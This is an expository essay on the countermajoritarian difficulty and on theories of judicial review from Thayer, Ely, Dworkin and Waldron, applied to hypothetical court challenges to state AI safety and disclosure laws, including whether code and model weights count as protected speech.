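# The countermajoritarian difficulty and judicial review of AI safety laws

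## What judicial review is and Bickel's objection to it

Judicial review is a court's power to refuse to apply a law because it conflicts with the constitution. In the United States, federal judges have this power but are not elected. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and they normally serve for life. When they strike down a statute, they override the elected officials who enacted it. Alexander Bickel, a law professor at Yale, named this problem the countermajoritarian difficulty in 1962, and American constitutional scholars have grappled with it ever since.

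Legislatures have begun to write binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and the companies that must obey those rules can ask a court to void them. Three kinds of rule matter here:

- Compelled disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.
- A ban on certain outputs or tools. A state might forbid apps that turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude.
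- Permission before release. A legislature might bar a company from releasing an advanced model until an agency has licensed it.

The Constitution treats reporting requirements and sales bans differently, so a state that can require a company to file a report may still lack the power to keep the company's product off the market.

### Where the power comes from

The Constitution does not explicitly give courts the power to void statutes, though some of the Framers expected the Supreme Court to judge the validity of Congress's laws, according to the National Archives' exhibition *The Charters of Freedom*. Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for this power before the Court existed, in *The Federalist 78* (1788), one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution.

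Hamilton argued that the people delegate power to legislators on terms set by the constitution, so an act that breaks those terms is void. To deny this, he wrote, would be to say "that the deputy is greater than his principal". Somebody must therefore compare statutes with the constitution, and judges already interpret laws. When two ordinary statutes clash, judges follow the later one, because the same authority has changed its mind. When a statute clashes with the constitution, they follow the constitution, even though it is older, because it is the act of a superior authority. On this view, the people are above both judges and legislators, so judicial review does not place judges above the legislature.

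Hamilton took up two objections. One was that judges would pass off their own wishes as the constitution's meaning. He replied that they could do the same in reading any statute, so the objection, if it proved anything, would prove that there should be no judges separate from the legislature. His reply is weakened by the fact that a legislature can correct a bad reading of a statute by amending it, but has no such remedy for a bad reading of the constitution.

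The other objection concerned laws that most people want, and Hamilton rejected it. He argued that the constitution binds the people until they change it by a formal act, and that their representatives may not depart from it even when they are certain that a majority now wants them to. He granted that judges would need unusual fortitude to enforce it against a majority, which was one of his reasons for giving them life tenure. He also expected much of their influence to come before any ruling, since lawmakers who foresee trouble in court will moderate a bill before they pass it. He found this power tolerable because courts are weak. They command neither the army nor the budget and have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". Bickel took the title of his book from this passage. Others at the time were less reassured, including "Brutus", a pseudonymous opponent of ratification, who called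 the judges' authority an "uncontroulable power".

The Supreme Court first used judicial review to reject an act of Congress in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). According to the National Archives' *Marbury v. Madison (1803)*, the outgoing president, John Adams, had issued William Marbury a commission as a justice of the peace, and the new secretary of state, James Madison, refused to deliver it. Marbury went directly to the Supreme Court and asked it to order Madison to do so. Chief Justice John Marshall read an act of Congress as allowing Marbury to start his case there, but found that the Constitution did not. He refused to apply the act, so Marbury got no order. The Court gave up the minor power to hear such cases first while claiming the much larger power to refuse to apply unconstitutional laws.

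Marshall relied on extreme cases in his reasoning, which Justia's *Judicial Review* sets out step by step. If Congress taxed exports from a state, or let a court convict for treason on the word of one witness, it would violate the Constitution, which by its own terms ranks above ordinary statutes. A judge who enforced such a law would break the oath to support the Constitution. Later readers have often taken *Marbury* to make the Court the supreme interpreter of the Constitution. Teaching American History's *Marbury v. Madison* rejects that reading because Marshall wrote that judges have a duty "to say what the law is", not that they alone have it.

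The Supreme Court next applied judicial review to state laws in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), a stark example of the democratic problem. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Fletcher v. Peck* (2020), Georgia's legislature sold 35 million acres to speculators at a very low price in 1795. It soon emerged that most of the legislators who voted for the sale had taken bribes or owned shares in the companies that bought the land. Voters removed several of them, and the new legislature declared the sale void and had the old law burned in public. The Court then held that the law cancelling the sale was invalid, because the Constitution bars states from impairing contracts and later purchasers had bought the land in good faith.

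Federal courts can void both federal and state statutes, and have done so for more than two centuries. State judges have the same duty toward the laws of their own states, because the Supremacy Clause binds them to federal law, "any Thing in the Constitution or Laws of any State to the Contrary notwithstanding". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the power over state laws was more important. He said the national government could do without review of acts of Congress, but the Union would be in danger if courts could not void state laws. AB 2013 is a state law, as are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require companies training the most capable models to publish safety frameworks. Nobody seriously disputes that a court may void any of these laws if it conflicts with the Constitution, but people disagree about when judges should find such a conflict.

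### Bickel's argument

Bickel (1962) made the objection in a few pages of the opening chapter of *The Least Dangerous Branch*. It can be stated as the following premises and conclusion.

1. In a democracy, government answers to a majority of living voters, and a majority that changes its mind can reverse what government has done.
2. Legislators and elected executives answer to that majority.
3. Federal judges do not. Voters neither choose them nor remove them.
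4. A court that voids a statute therefore acts against the prevailing majority.
5. The majority cannot reverse the court by an ordinary vote.

Bickel concludes that judicial review is a "deviant institution" in American democracy. It is open to the charge that it is undemocratic, and it needs a justification that ordinary lawmaking does not.

Bickel rejected both Hamilton's answer and Marshall's version of it. Friedman and Lemos's *Dysfunction, Deference, and Judicial Review* quotes passages from his book in which he called "the people" in whose name Marshall spoke an abstraction. He wrote that the Court thwarts the "representatives of the actual people of the here and now". The voters who elected the present legislature are alive, unlike the generation that ratified the Constitution.

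Bickel also saw that premise 2 needed defending, because political scientists of his day wrote a great deal about pressure groups and many powerful officials are not elected. He replied that a minority gets its way only if it can command a majority of legislators, who in turn need a majority of voters. He added that most generals and administrators report to someone who has to win an election.

The complaint was older than Bickel. *The Birth of an Academic Obsession* (Friedman 2002) traces it back to about 1800 and finds it most common between 1890 and 1925, when courts struck down the income tax and child labour laws soon after legislatures had passed them. Bickel's teachers had taken part in those disputes. Earlier critics had occasionally protested against particular rulings, and Bickel recast their complaint as a permanent problem with judicial review itself.

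### Where the replies strike

Premise 1 equates democracy with majority rule, which some critics reject. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar who has argued that American democracy was never meant to be majoritarian, calls the effort to reconcile judicial review with democracy "a misguided and impossible quest". Some of Bickel's own remarks support these critics. In 1971, attacking the Supreme Court's rulings on equal electoral districts, he pointed to the Senate and said that "we don't choose to do everything by simple majority vote". Friedman concludes that Bickel seemed to rely on a majoritarian picture of American government only when he was comparing it with the courts.

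Premise 2, that legislatures speak for majorities, was doubtful when Bickel wrote and is more doubtful now. Friedman and Lemos note that in the early 1960s the largest and smallest congressional districts differed by more than 100,000 people in all but five states. Courts have since required districts of roughly equal population, but the way voters cluster and the way parties draw district lines still produce legislatures that most voters did not choose. By one count they report, a party that won fewer votes than its rival controlled a state senate 146 times and a state house 121 times between 1968 and 2016. Friedman and Lemos think the reasons for and against deference have little to do with how well a legislature reflects public opinion, so they do not conclude that judges should defer less. That seems right as far as it goes, because a legislature's failure to represent the majority does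 not give judges a better claim to speak for the people.

Critics accept premise 3 but say it singles out judges for a condition they share with other officials. Friedman points out that governors of the Federal Reserve have much the same independence as Supreme Court justices, yet constitutional scholars almost never ask whether the central bank is democratic. Bickel's answer about generals does not cover officials whom a president may remove only for cause. If the critics are right, judicial review still needs a justification, but it no longer looks deviant.

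Premise 4 is a factual claim that holds for some rulings and not others. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), five years before Bickel's book, that the Court is a political institution as well as a legal one, and that its decisions rarely depart for long from the views of the dominant political majority. In a 1966 survey cited by Friedman, 57 per cent of respondents approved of the ruling that congressional districts must have equal populations and about 19 per cent disapproved, so the Court was closer to the public than the politicians were on that issue. But in polling he cites on the Court's 1963 decision against compulsory prayer and Bible reading in state schools, 70 per cent disapproved and 24 per cent approved. Friedman adds that most of what courts invalidate is the work of minor officials, who are also unelected. Whether a ruling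 defeats a majority therefore has to be checked case by case, and the fact that a legislature passed the law doesn't settle it.

Friedman responds to the whole argument by explaining its history. He thinks the countermajoritarian difficulty preoccupied mid-century scholars because they liked what the liberal Supreme Court of the 1950s and 1960s was doing but had learned from their teachers to distrust courts that did such things. This history is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the scholars were wrong to worry. Friedman concedes this when he grants that political theorists have a real question to answer about courts and democracy.

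### The defence that readers forget

Bickel's *The Least Dangerous Branch* defends judicial review, though people who know only one phrase from it tend to remember it as an attack. Bickel stated the objection as strongly as he could because he wanted an answer that would hold up against it. According to an essay on SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Supreme Court, he had clerked for Justice Felix Frankfurter while the Court was considering *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, and he believed that the Court had decided it correctly. He therefore needed a theory of judicial review that did not condemn *Brown*.

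Bickel began his answer by observing that a law has immediate practical effects, which its authors intend, but may also bear on more general and lasting values in ways they did not foresee or weigh. He argued that good government should serve both practical needs and lasting values, and that legislatures under pressure to solve an immediate problem tend to neglect the values. Somebody has to work out what those values are and apply them to new facts, and Bickel thought the Supreme Court was the institution best equipped to be their "pronouncer and guardian".

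Part of the reason is that judges don't depend on the next election. Bickel also wrote that courts can judge a law after experience has tested the hopes behind it. They lose this advantage when a company asks them to block an AI statute before it takes effect, because they have no experience of the law to judge it by.

Bickel's defence covers only rulings that rest on principle in his sense, such as freedom of speech. It does not justify a judge replacing a legislature's policy with a better one. Whether a developer should report a serious accident within three days or fifteen is a question of policy, so a judge who struck down one deadline because another seemed wiser would have no answer to the countermajoritarian difficulty. Bickel also urged courts to avoid deciding many cases at all, for reasons of prudence.

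Harry Wellington, who wrote the foreword to the book's 1986 edition, says that Bickel's claim about guardianship divides constitutional scholars. Even those who accept it disagree about how judges should identify the enduring values and how much weight each should get. The constitutional text seldom settles the matter, and conscientious judges can read it differently. Bickel explained why a society might want a guardian of principle, but a legislature that loses in court can still ask why the judge's reading of the principle should prevail over its own. Another essay on SCOTUSblog calls the book "profoundly conflicted" and reports that Bickel had disowned its core argument by the end of his career. Other scholars have instead tried to justify judicial review by the state of the democratic process or the clarity of the constitutional violation.

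### Why a constitutional ruling is hard to undo

Premise 5 explains why these cases matter so much. If a court reads the word "developer" in an AI statute so narrowly that it excludes companies that adapt someone else's model, the legislature can rewrite the definition at its next session. But if the court holds that the statute's reporting duty violates the First Amendment's protection of speech, passing the same words again achieves nothing, because the next judge will void them for the same reason. The legislature can try a different law that avoids the fault, or hope that a higher or later court rules differently. Otherwise it needs a constitutional amendment, which ordinarily takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states.

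The school prayer rulings show how high that barrier is. In 1964, according to a poll that Friedman cites, 77 per cent of Americans favoured an amendment to allow prayer in state schools. Members of Congress introduced numerous proposals, but none became part of the Constitution, so the rulings stood.

Wellington suggests that this finality, more than the judges' lack of an electoral mandate, distinguishes constitutional decisions from the many other important decisions that unelected officials make. Bickel's own view was subtler than premise 5. Following Abraham Lincoln, he held that a Court decision is not final "as a political rule" until the institutions that voters control have accepted it. Some history supports this view, since politicians defied the Court in Andrew Jackson's time and threatened its existence during Reconstruction. But for a state that has just lost a case about its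 AI law, this remedy would take decades.

When the Supreme Court interprets the federal Constitution, its interpretation binds every state, so a ruling against one state's statute can lead courts to strike down similar statutes elsewhere. A trial judge's ruling carries much less weight and can be appealed.

### How closely a judge looks

Judges have developed three main levels of scrutiny for reviewing laws, none of which appears in the Constitution. The levels differ in how suspicious judges are of a law and in who has to prove what.

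Adam Winkler, a law professor at UCLA, studied published federal decisions from 1990 to 2003 and reported that 30 per cent of laws survived strict scrutiny, the hardest test. In free speech cases, 22 per cent did. His paper, *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (2006), is the best-known count of outcomes under that test. The other two entries in the last column are based on lawyers' general experience.

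| Test | Who must prove what | How often laws survive |
|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | The challenger must show that the law has no reasonable relation to any legitimate aim | Nearly always |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The government must show that the law advances a substantial or important interest without restricting much more than that interest requires | Sometimes; results vary widely |
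| Strict scrutiny | The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Seldom; 30 per cent in Winkler's count |

A law might require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish their plans for preventing disasters. Under rational-basis review, the state needs no evidence and wins if a legislator could reasonably have thought that publication would make companies more careful, even if no legislator said so. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the danger is real and that publication reduces it without unduly limiting the company's freedom to choose its own words. Under strict scrutiny, the state must also explain why a less intrusive measure, such as a confidential report to an agency, would not work as well.

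In effect, courts manage Bickel's problem through the levels of scrutiny. The difficulty hardly arises under rational-basis review, which leaves nearly everything to the legislature, but it arises in full under strict scrutiny, where the judge's assessment of need and evidence takes priority over the legislature's. Courts apply rational-basis review to most business regulation, but they often apply a stricter test to laws that restrict or compel speech. An AI company therefore has a strong reason to argue that a law it dislikes is a law about speech.

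## When judges may overrule a legislature: four accounts

Suppose a state legislature votes by a wide margin to make every frontier developer publish a safety plan. The plan must explain how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds one. A company sues, arguing that the plan is compelled speech, meaning speech the state requires, and that the First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent. This hypothetical statute resembles SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Assume for the moment that no earlier ruling decides the case.

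Four legal theorists would advise the judge differently. James Bradley Thayer would have her void the law only if the legislature had made a clear mistake about the constitution. John Hart Ely would have her check whether the political process had broken down. Ronald Dworkin thought that some rights against majorities are part of democracy, so a judge who enforces them is not acting undemocratically. Jeremy Waldron doubts that judges should have the power to void laws at all. All four would probably let this statute stand, but for such different reasons that a small change in the facts could make them disagree.

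### Thayer's rule of clear mistake

Thayer, a Harvard law professor, argued in *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law* (1893) that American courts had traditionally voided a statute only when its conflict with the constitution was beyond reasonable dispute. At the time, conservative lawyers were urging courts to block new economic regulations.

Thayer began by asking who interprets the constitution first. A legislature cannot pass a law without deciding, at least tacitly, that the constitution permits it. A court considers the matter only if somebody finds it worthwhile to sue, so the legislature's interpretation is often the only one. Thayer inferred that the constitution entrusts legislatures with interpreting it, and that judges owe those interpretations real respect.

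Thayer then separated the question of what the constitution means from the question of whether a judge may disregard a statute. A judge who had to answer only the first would give her best reading of the constitution. But constitutional language often allows several readings, and where it does, Thayer held that the choice belongs to the legislature: "whatever choice is rational is constitutional". A judge may therefore believe that a law is unconstitutional and still have a duty to enforce it. She may refuse only if the lawmakers' mistake is "so clear that it is not open to rational question".

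Thayer's rule requires more deference than rational-basis review, which concerns only whether a law could reasonably serve its purpose. Under his rule, judges ask whether lawmakers could reasonably have read the constitution as allowing the law, and nothing in his argument exempts freedom of speech. Thayer also favored restraint because he wanted voters to understand how much harm legislatures are free to do, so that they would hold legislators responsible for it instead of looking to courts for rescue.

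The safety-plan case is easy on this view. Many lawyers would compare the plan to the reports that companies already file about their finances and products. Others would reply that a plan for preventing disasters contains opinions as well as facts. Since both positions are reasonable, the judge would uphold the statute without deciding which is better. She would void it if it also made developers endorse the governor's re-election, because nobody could rationally reconcile that with freedom of speech. One complication is that Thayer treated state laws challenged under the federal Constitution differently from acts of Congress. Moyn and Stern (2025) describe his rule as a theory of congressional prerogative.

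Thayer relied on early cases in which judges said they would void only laws in "manifest contradiction" with the constitution. Law & Liberty's *Why Thayer is Clearly Mistaken about Judicial Restraint* argues that he misunderstood those cases. A judge who requires a clear conflict may mean only that it must be clear to her once she has studied the text and its history. That standard is much easier to meet than one requiring a conflict that no rational person could deny.

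The more damaging objection is that a judge who upheld whatever trained lawyers could defend would have upheld segregated schools, because plenty of trained lawyers defended them in 1954. Learned Hand, a celebrated judge whom Thayer had influenced, came to doubt even *Brown v. Board of Education*. Dworkin, in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), called this kind of restraint "passivism" and complained that it reads limits on the majority out of the Constitution. A follower of Thayer can reply that no rational reading of equal protection allowed segregation, but then "rational" has come to mean something close to "correct". Or he can say, as Thayer did, that reform should come from the voters. That answer works only if the people a law injures can help vote out the legislators who passed it, and in much of the segregated South black citizens could not.

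### Footnote 4 and Ely's theory

The Supreme Court had already raised this problem in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). Congress had banned the shipment between states of filled milk, in which vegetable oil replaces the butterfat. Justice Harlan Stone, writing for the Court, found the ban rational and upheld it. In his fourth footnote he suggested that rationality might not be enough for three kinds of law:

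- laws that seem to fall within a specific prohibition of the Constitution, such as those in the Bill of Rights;
- laws that restrict the political processes through which people could ordinarily get a bad law repealed;
- laws directed at religious, national or racial minorities, or that reflect prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" whom ordinary politics may fail to protect.

A clerk who worked on the footnote later revealed that its first paragraph was included to secure the Chief Justice's agreement. Ely built a theory on the second and third paragraphs in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978), which became part of his book *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He rejected Bickel's hope that judges could identify a society's enduring values, because he thought that judges who look for such values end up revising laws to suit themselves. He wanted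 judges to police the way a society makes its choices and to leave the choices themselves to politics.

Ely argued that elections protect most people, because a majority can remove representatives who treat it badly, but not a minority whose votes those representatives don't need. The framers tried to protect such minorities by listing certain rights and by dividing power so widely that no single faction could control the national government. Ely concluded from the history of black Americans that these protections could fail. He therefore argued that representatives need a further duty, which judges can enforce, to consider the interests of everyone they govern.

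Ely explained how such a duty works through the idea of virtual representation. When American colonists complained of taxation without representation, their British opponents pointed out that Manchester elected no members of Parliament either. The colonists answered that a tax on Manchester also fell on English voters, who would resist it, whereas a tax on America might fall on none of those voters and could even lower their own taxes. Ely thought the British had misapplied a sound principle. If the law ties the treatment of people without power to that of people who have it, the powerful will protect both. That is why the Supreme Court forbade states to tax goods from other states more heavily than local ones. The Court did not have to set a maximum rate, because local manufacturers would fight any rate that hurt them.

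The company's best argument here relies on the first paragraph of the footnote, since the Bill of Rights protects speech. Ely accepted that judges must enforce specific clauses. But he valued the Court's protection of political expression because it keeps the political process open, and a duty to publish a safety plan does not close that process. The company can still criticise the law, lobby against it and support candidates who promise repeal, while voters gain information. A judge who followed Ely would therefore uphold the statute. She would strike down a clause forbidding developers to criticise the state's AI policy, however large the majority behind it, and she would closely scrutinise bans on election deepfakes because they restrict speech about candidates.

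Critics doubt that anyone can police the political process without judging its outcomes. Legislators dislike burglars and treat them harshly, yet nobody thinks courts should protect burglars from the majority. To distinguish burglars from a racial minority, a judge has to decide which hostility is justified, which is a value judgment. Critics to Ely's left had a related complaint. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Turning the Law on Its Head*, his colleague Richard Parker objected that Ely attended to process and neglected fundamental rights.

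Ely anticipated part of this. He granted that one could call fair participation a value, but argued that courts should enforce it before other values because the Constitution is mainly about it, enforcing it supports representative democracy, and judges are well placed to do so from outside politics. These are good reasons for judges to prefer one kind of value, but a judge cannot use them to determine which losing groups have suffered a failure of the process. The company may claim to belong to such a group.

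### Can a few rich companies be an unprotected minority?

Frontier developers have a better claim to judicial protection than their wealth suggests. They are few, and a law that binds only them places no direct burden on most voters. Ely quotes a Pennsylvania court that asked in 1851 who would stand up for individuals whom the legislature had "selected from the mass" for laws affecting their property. He also quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who warned in 1949 that officials who can choose a few targets escape the political retribution that a general law would bring. Companies cannot vote, and a company based in another state may have very few employees who vote where the law applies. Ely regarded out-of-state businesses as a clear example of a group without political power.

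Still, a group can be small and distinct without being insular. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, explains that an insular minority shares too few interests with other people to build coalitions. Frontier developers share interests with investors, employees, suppliers and business customers, and they can afford lobbyists. Waldron adds that losing a vote does not make a group oppressed. If it did, every contested statute would be suspect.

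The claim of prejudice is weak too. Lawmakers who regulate a company because of what its products might do are not showing the kind of hostility Stone had in mind. Jackson also allowed for reasonable distinctions related to a law's purpose, and a law about the dangers of the most capable models has an obvious reason to cover the companies that train them. The makers of filled milk were also a small group of businesses that Congress had singled out, and Stone applied only the most lenient test to the law that restricted them.

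Frontier developers as a class, then, do not qualify, though a particular company might. If the legislature demanded safety plans only from developers based in other states, or if a local company had helped write a threshold that covered only its one rival, those would be failures of the kind Ely described. The natural remedy would be equal treatment, so the state could pass the law again for all comparable developers, and no company would gain a right to keep its safety plan secret. The claim for developers as a class would become stronger only if they repeatedly lost votes despite their money and lawmakers imposed burdens on them but not on other dangerous industries.

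### Katyal and people subject to automated decisions

Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, finds a more convincing minority among the people about whom AI systems make decisions. She writes that governments increasingly hand public functions to private contractors, use software to predict people's behavior, and automate decisions. If the training data contain too few members of a group, or record past discrimination against it, the system may treat that group badly. She compares this with the failure that worried Stone and Ely, because the people affected are missing from the process that governs them.

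In one of her examples, a 27-year-old West Virginian with severe developmental disabilities had her Medicaid funding cut from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. A federal court found a violation of due process (the right to fair procedure) because the contractor had disclosed no ascertainable standards. In Houston, teachers challenged secret software that had led to twelve of them being dismissed. Experts who saw the source code concluded that the teachers could not meaningfully verify their scores, and the court sided with the teachers on due process.

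Both challenges concerned public bodies' use of algorithms that no electorate had voted for, so the countermajoritarian difficulty barely arose. These constitutional protections also bind governments but not private businesses, which leaves a large gap when an employer or lender uses similar software. Katyal therefore wants independent courts or court-like bodies to review AI systems on behalf of the people those systems affect. Her model is the impact assessment that European data protection law requires for high-risk uses of personal data, and she compares the data "controller" who carries it out to a judge. That comparison fails because the controller decides why and how to use the data, and so is assessing its own project. Her analogy between data and votes is also loose, because a better dataset may make a system more accurate for a group without giving its members any say over how officials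 use the system.

Her adaptation is also relevant to a kind of suit she does not discuss. A legislature might require companies to let independent auditors test their hiring software for bias and to publish the results, and a vendor might challenge the law as compelled speech. Ely argues that judges should step in for people whom legislators ignore. Here the legislature has acted to protect such people, so a judge who voided the law would remove the protection that Ely's theory is meant to secure. That is a reason for restraint but not a complete defence of the law, because the First Amendment has no exception for good motives, and a law with an admirable purpose can still force a company to publish an opinion it rejects.

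### Dworkin's account of democracy

Ely and Bickel assumed that democracy means, roughly, government by the majority. Dworkin, a legal philosopher, thought this assumption had created the whole problem.

Dworkin distinguished two kinds of group action, statistical and communal. When currency traders drive up the price of the yen, their action is statistical, because each acts alone and "the market" is only a name for the combined result. An orchestra's performance is communal, because each musician intends to contribute to a shared performance and shares in its success or failure. On a statistical view of democracy, the people govern when policy matches what most individuals want, whereas on Dworkin's communal view, they govern when citizens act together as equal members and share responsibility for what their government does.

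A person can share that responsibility only if the community treats her as a member. Dworkin observed that even Germans who had opposed Hitler might feel some responsibility for Nazi crimes, but that it would be absurd for German Jews to feel it. He set out three conditions of membership:

- Participation: every citizen has a role in politics, and no rule limits that role on the ground that she is worth less than others. This requires voting rights and free political speech.
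- Stake: collective decisions show equal concern for everyone's interests.
- Independence: the government leaves citizens to form their own moral and political convictions.

In Dworkin's view, a majority that violates these conditions no longer acts for the people as a whole, so a court that stops it does not harm democracy and may repair it. He did not claim this about every limit on majorities. *Dworkin's Incomplete Interpretation of Democracy* (2018) identifies two common intuitions that his theory has to answer: that democracy needs roughly majoritarian decision-making, and that judges should follow the law rather than their own politics.

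We can infer what Dworkin would have thought of the safety plan from his work on corporate speech. In 2010 he attacked *Citizens United* in The New York Review of Books. The Supreme Court had held in that case, by five votes to four, that corporations may spend as much as they wish on election advertisements. Dworkin argued that free speech protects the dignity of individual speakers, which a corporation lacks, and also informs the public and exposes official dishonesty. He was willing to compel a good deal of speech to keep the public informed. He wanted advertisements to name their main corporate funders and report how many shareholders had objected, and the chief executive of the largest funder to appear on screen and say that the advertisement served the company's financial interests. He distinguished rules meant to deter speech from rules meant to prevent deception.

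On Dworkin's reasoning, the judge should uphold the law, because a safety plan informs the public and insults nobody's dignity. She should object if the law made individual engineers swear that they believe advanced AI is dangerous, because the state would be intruding on their convictions. A lower-court judge could not fully follow Dworkin, however, because the majority in *Citizens United* rejected his view of corporate speakers.

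Waldron objects that Dworkin neglects the question of who decides. Even if a committee that barred women made a wise decision about voting rights and so improved democracy, barring them would still have been unfair. Waldron also says the claim that majorities have authority only among people who respect one another's rights is ambiguous. It could mean that people must have the correct view of those rights, a standard no society has ever met. If they must instead try in good faith to work out what those rights are, many legislatures qualify, and courts have no special reason to intervene.

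Dworkin's essay contains part of a reply. He held that the principle of stake requires only a good-faith attempt to show equal concern, and that no court should overturn a decision that meets this standard. He thought judges should intervene when a decision instead reflects prejudice or partisanship. This brings him closer to Waldron than their dispute suggests. But someone must still decide whether the attempt was made in good faith, and Dworkin would let a judge decide.

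### Waldron's case against judicial review

Waldron's target is what he calls strong judicial review, in which a court can refuse to apply a statute and so turn it into a dead letter. He has no quarrel here with weaker forms. British judges, for example, may declare that a statute is incompatible with human rights, but the statute remains in force unless the legislative process changes it. His argument rests on four assumptions about a society:

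1. Its democratic institutions are in reasonably good order, including a legislature that all adults can help to elect.
2. Its courts are also in good order, though they do not represent voters.
3. Most of its citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
4. People who share that commitment disagree, seriously and in good faith, about what those rights require.

Somebody has to settle such disagreements. Waldron imagines a citizen who has lost and asks why these particular people should decide, and why those who agreed with her did not count for more. A legislature can give her decent answers, because she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing its members, and majority voting among them gives each opinion as much weight as possible while counting all opinions equally. The Supreme Court has a harder time answering, because she did not elect the nine justices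 and their link to voters is only indirect. The justices also decide by majority vote, but they do not represent anyone, so they cannot defend this method as fair to constituents.

This unfairness might be tolerable if courts protected rights better, but Waldron denies that they do. Judges spend much of their effort on precedent and the wording of old texts. He points out that members of the British House of Commons argued directly about the ethical questions when they debated abortion in the 1960s. American courts have also struck down laws that protected people, including, by his count, about 170 labour statutes between 1880 and 1935.

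The leading reply, *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (Fallon 2008), distinguishes under-enforcement, which lets a law stand although it violates a right, from over-enforcement, which voids a law that violates none. If under-enforcement is usually worse, a second body with the power to block laws may be worth having even if its members are no wiser than legislators. Suppose, for illustration, that a legislature and a court each miss one violation in five and that their mistakes are independent. Both will miss only one violation in twenty-five. But having two bodies also means that more harmless laws are blocked. If each wrongly condemns one harmless law in five, at least one of them will condemn 36 per cent of harmless laws.

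That trade makes sense when the law would imprison a dissident, but less so when rights may lie on both sides. If the public has a right to protection from catastrophic accidents, a court that wrongly voids the safety-plan law leaves that right under-enforced. Hutchinson (2009) makes a more basic objection: no one has a reliable way to identify correct answers about rights, so arguments about outcomes depend in the end on arguments about process. This seems too sweeping, since people can know that slavery was wrong without first agreeing on a procedure. Fallon's argument still holds for grave violations, but it gives a company little help in challenging a modest duty to disclose.

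Waldron wrote about whether judges should have this power, and deliberately left aside how they should use it. An American judge who agrees with him cannot abolish judicial review. The closest she can come is to uphold a law that rests on a good-faith view of rights, and perhaps to record her doubts for the legislature to consider. She would therefore uphold the safety-plan statute if the four assumptions held in her state.

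The first is the most doubtful. Waldron calls the way Americans draw electoral districts disgraceful and concedes that American legislatures may be a special case. A lopsided vote for the safety plan would carry less authority if the governing party owed its majority to the district lines. Even then, Waldron would not automatically let a court decide. The judge would have to show that courts would do better, and that relying on them would not make legislators even more careless about rights.

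### A harder version of the statute

Now suppose the legislature also requires every safety plan to open with a sentence drafted by the state: "This company's models could cause the deaths of thousands of people." The company's directors believe this is false.

Thayer's judge would probably still uphold the law. A lawmaker could reasonably see the sentence as a warning like those on cigarette packets, and reasonable disagreement is enough. Waldron would also leave the matter to the legislature, provided his assumptions held, because people who care about free speech can disagree about it.

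A judge who followed Ely would find the case harder, because the danger of advanced AI is politically disputed and the state would be making its opponents argue its side. She might uphold the requirement if the company could print a rebuttal underneath, and strike it down if the statute forbade one. A judge who followed Dworkin would decide largely on the evidence. If the danger were well established, the required sentence would guard against deception. If experts were divided, the state would be using a company's own document to press a contested opinion on its readers, who do have convictions of their own to protect.

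American courts have not adopted any of these accounts in full. In a real safety-plan case, the judge would first have to decide whether the law regulated speech, because the level of scrutiny depends on the answer.

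## Whether a law about AI is a law about speech

A state law that required companies training advanced models to guard their data centres against intruders would govern conduct, so rational-basis review would apply and the state would almost certainly win any challenge. By contrast, a New York bill, S7263, would forbid chatbots to give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to practising medicine, law or another licensed profession without a licence. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Corbin Barthold (2026) calls this a restriction on the content of speech that would have to pass strict scrutiny, and he thinks it would fail.

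Most AI rules are harder to classify. A language model produces words, so a company can describe nearly any rule about it as a rule about speech. The company also sells the model, so the state can describe the same rule as a product safety rule. The judge's choice between these descriptions largely determines how much of the legislature's work she will re-examine.

Anyone making a free-speech claim also has to specify what they think is protected. Companies and their allies have claimed protection for a program's code, a model's weights, the developer's choices in training, the model's outputs, and the user's access to those outputs. A judge could accept some of these claims and reject the rest.

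### Source code and model weights

In the 1990s the federal government treated strong encryption software as a sensitive export that required a licence, and several people who wanted to publish such software sued. In one of these cases, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California agreed that cryptographers use source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read, to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

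*Junger v. Daley* (2000) left a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. But the court also said judges should consider that code makes machines do things when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

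A company that persuades a judge that code is speech may still lose, as *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and film studios sued him under a federal law against distributing such tools. The court accepted that the program was speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the law regulated what the program did to DVDs, not what it told programmers. It upheld an order forbidding Corley to post the program or link to it.

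The case for protecting model weights as speech is weaker. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns a prompt into an answer. The law professor Peter Salib points out in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that even GPT-3, an old and fairly small model, has hundreds of billions of them, and that nobody can predict what a model will do by reading them. The court in *Junger* protected code because people read it, but nobody reads a file of weights to learn what its developer thinks.

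A developer that publishes its weights could fairly argue that they deserve some First Amendment protection because researchers exchange them to study and modify models, much as cryptographers exchanged programs. However, *Corley* suggests that courts would apply intermediate scrutiny if the state restricted publication because of what the weights enable people to do. A rule that only required a developer to protect its weights from theft would not stop anyone from publishing, and would closely resemble the rule about data centres.

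### The developer's choices in training

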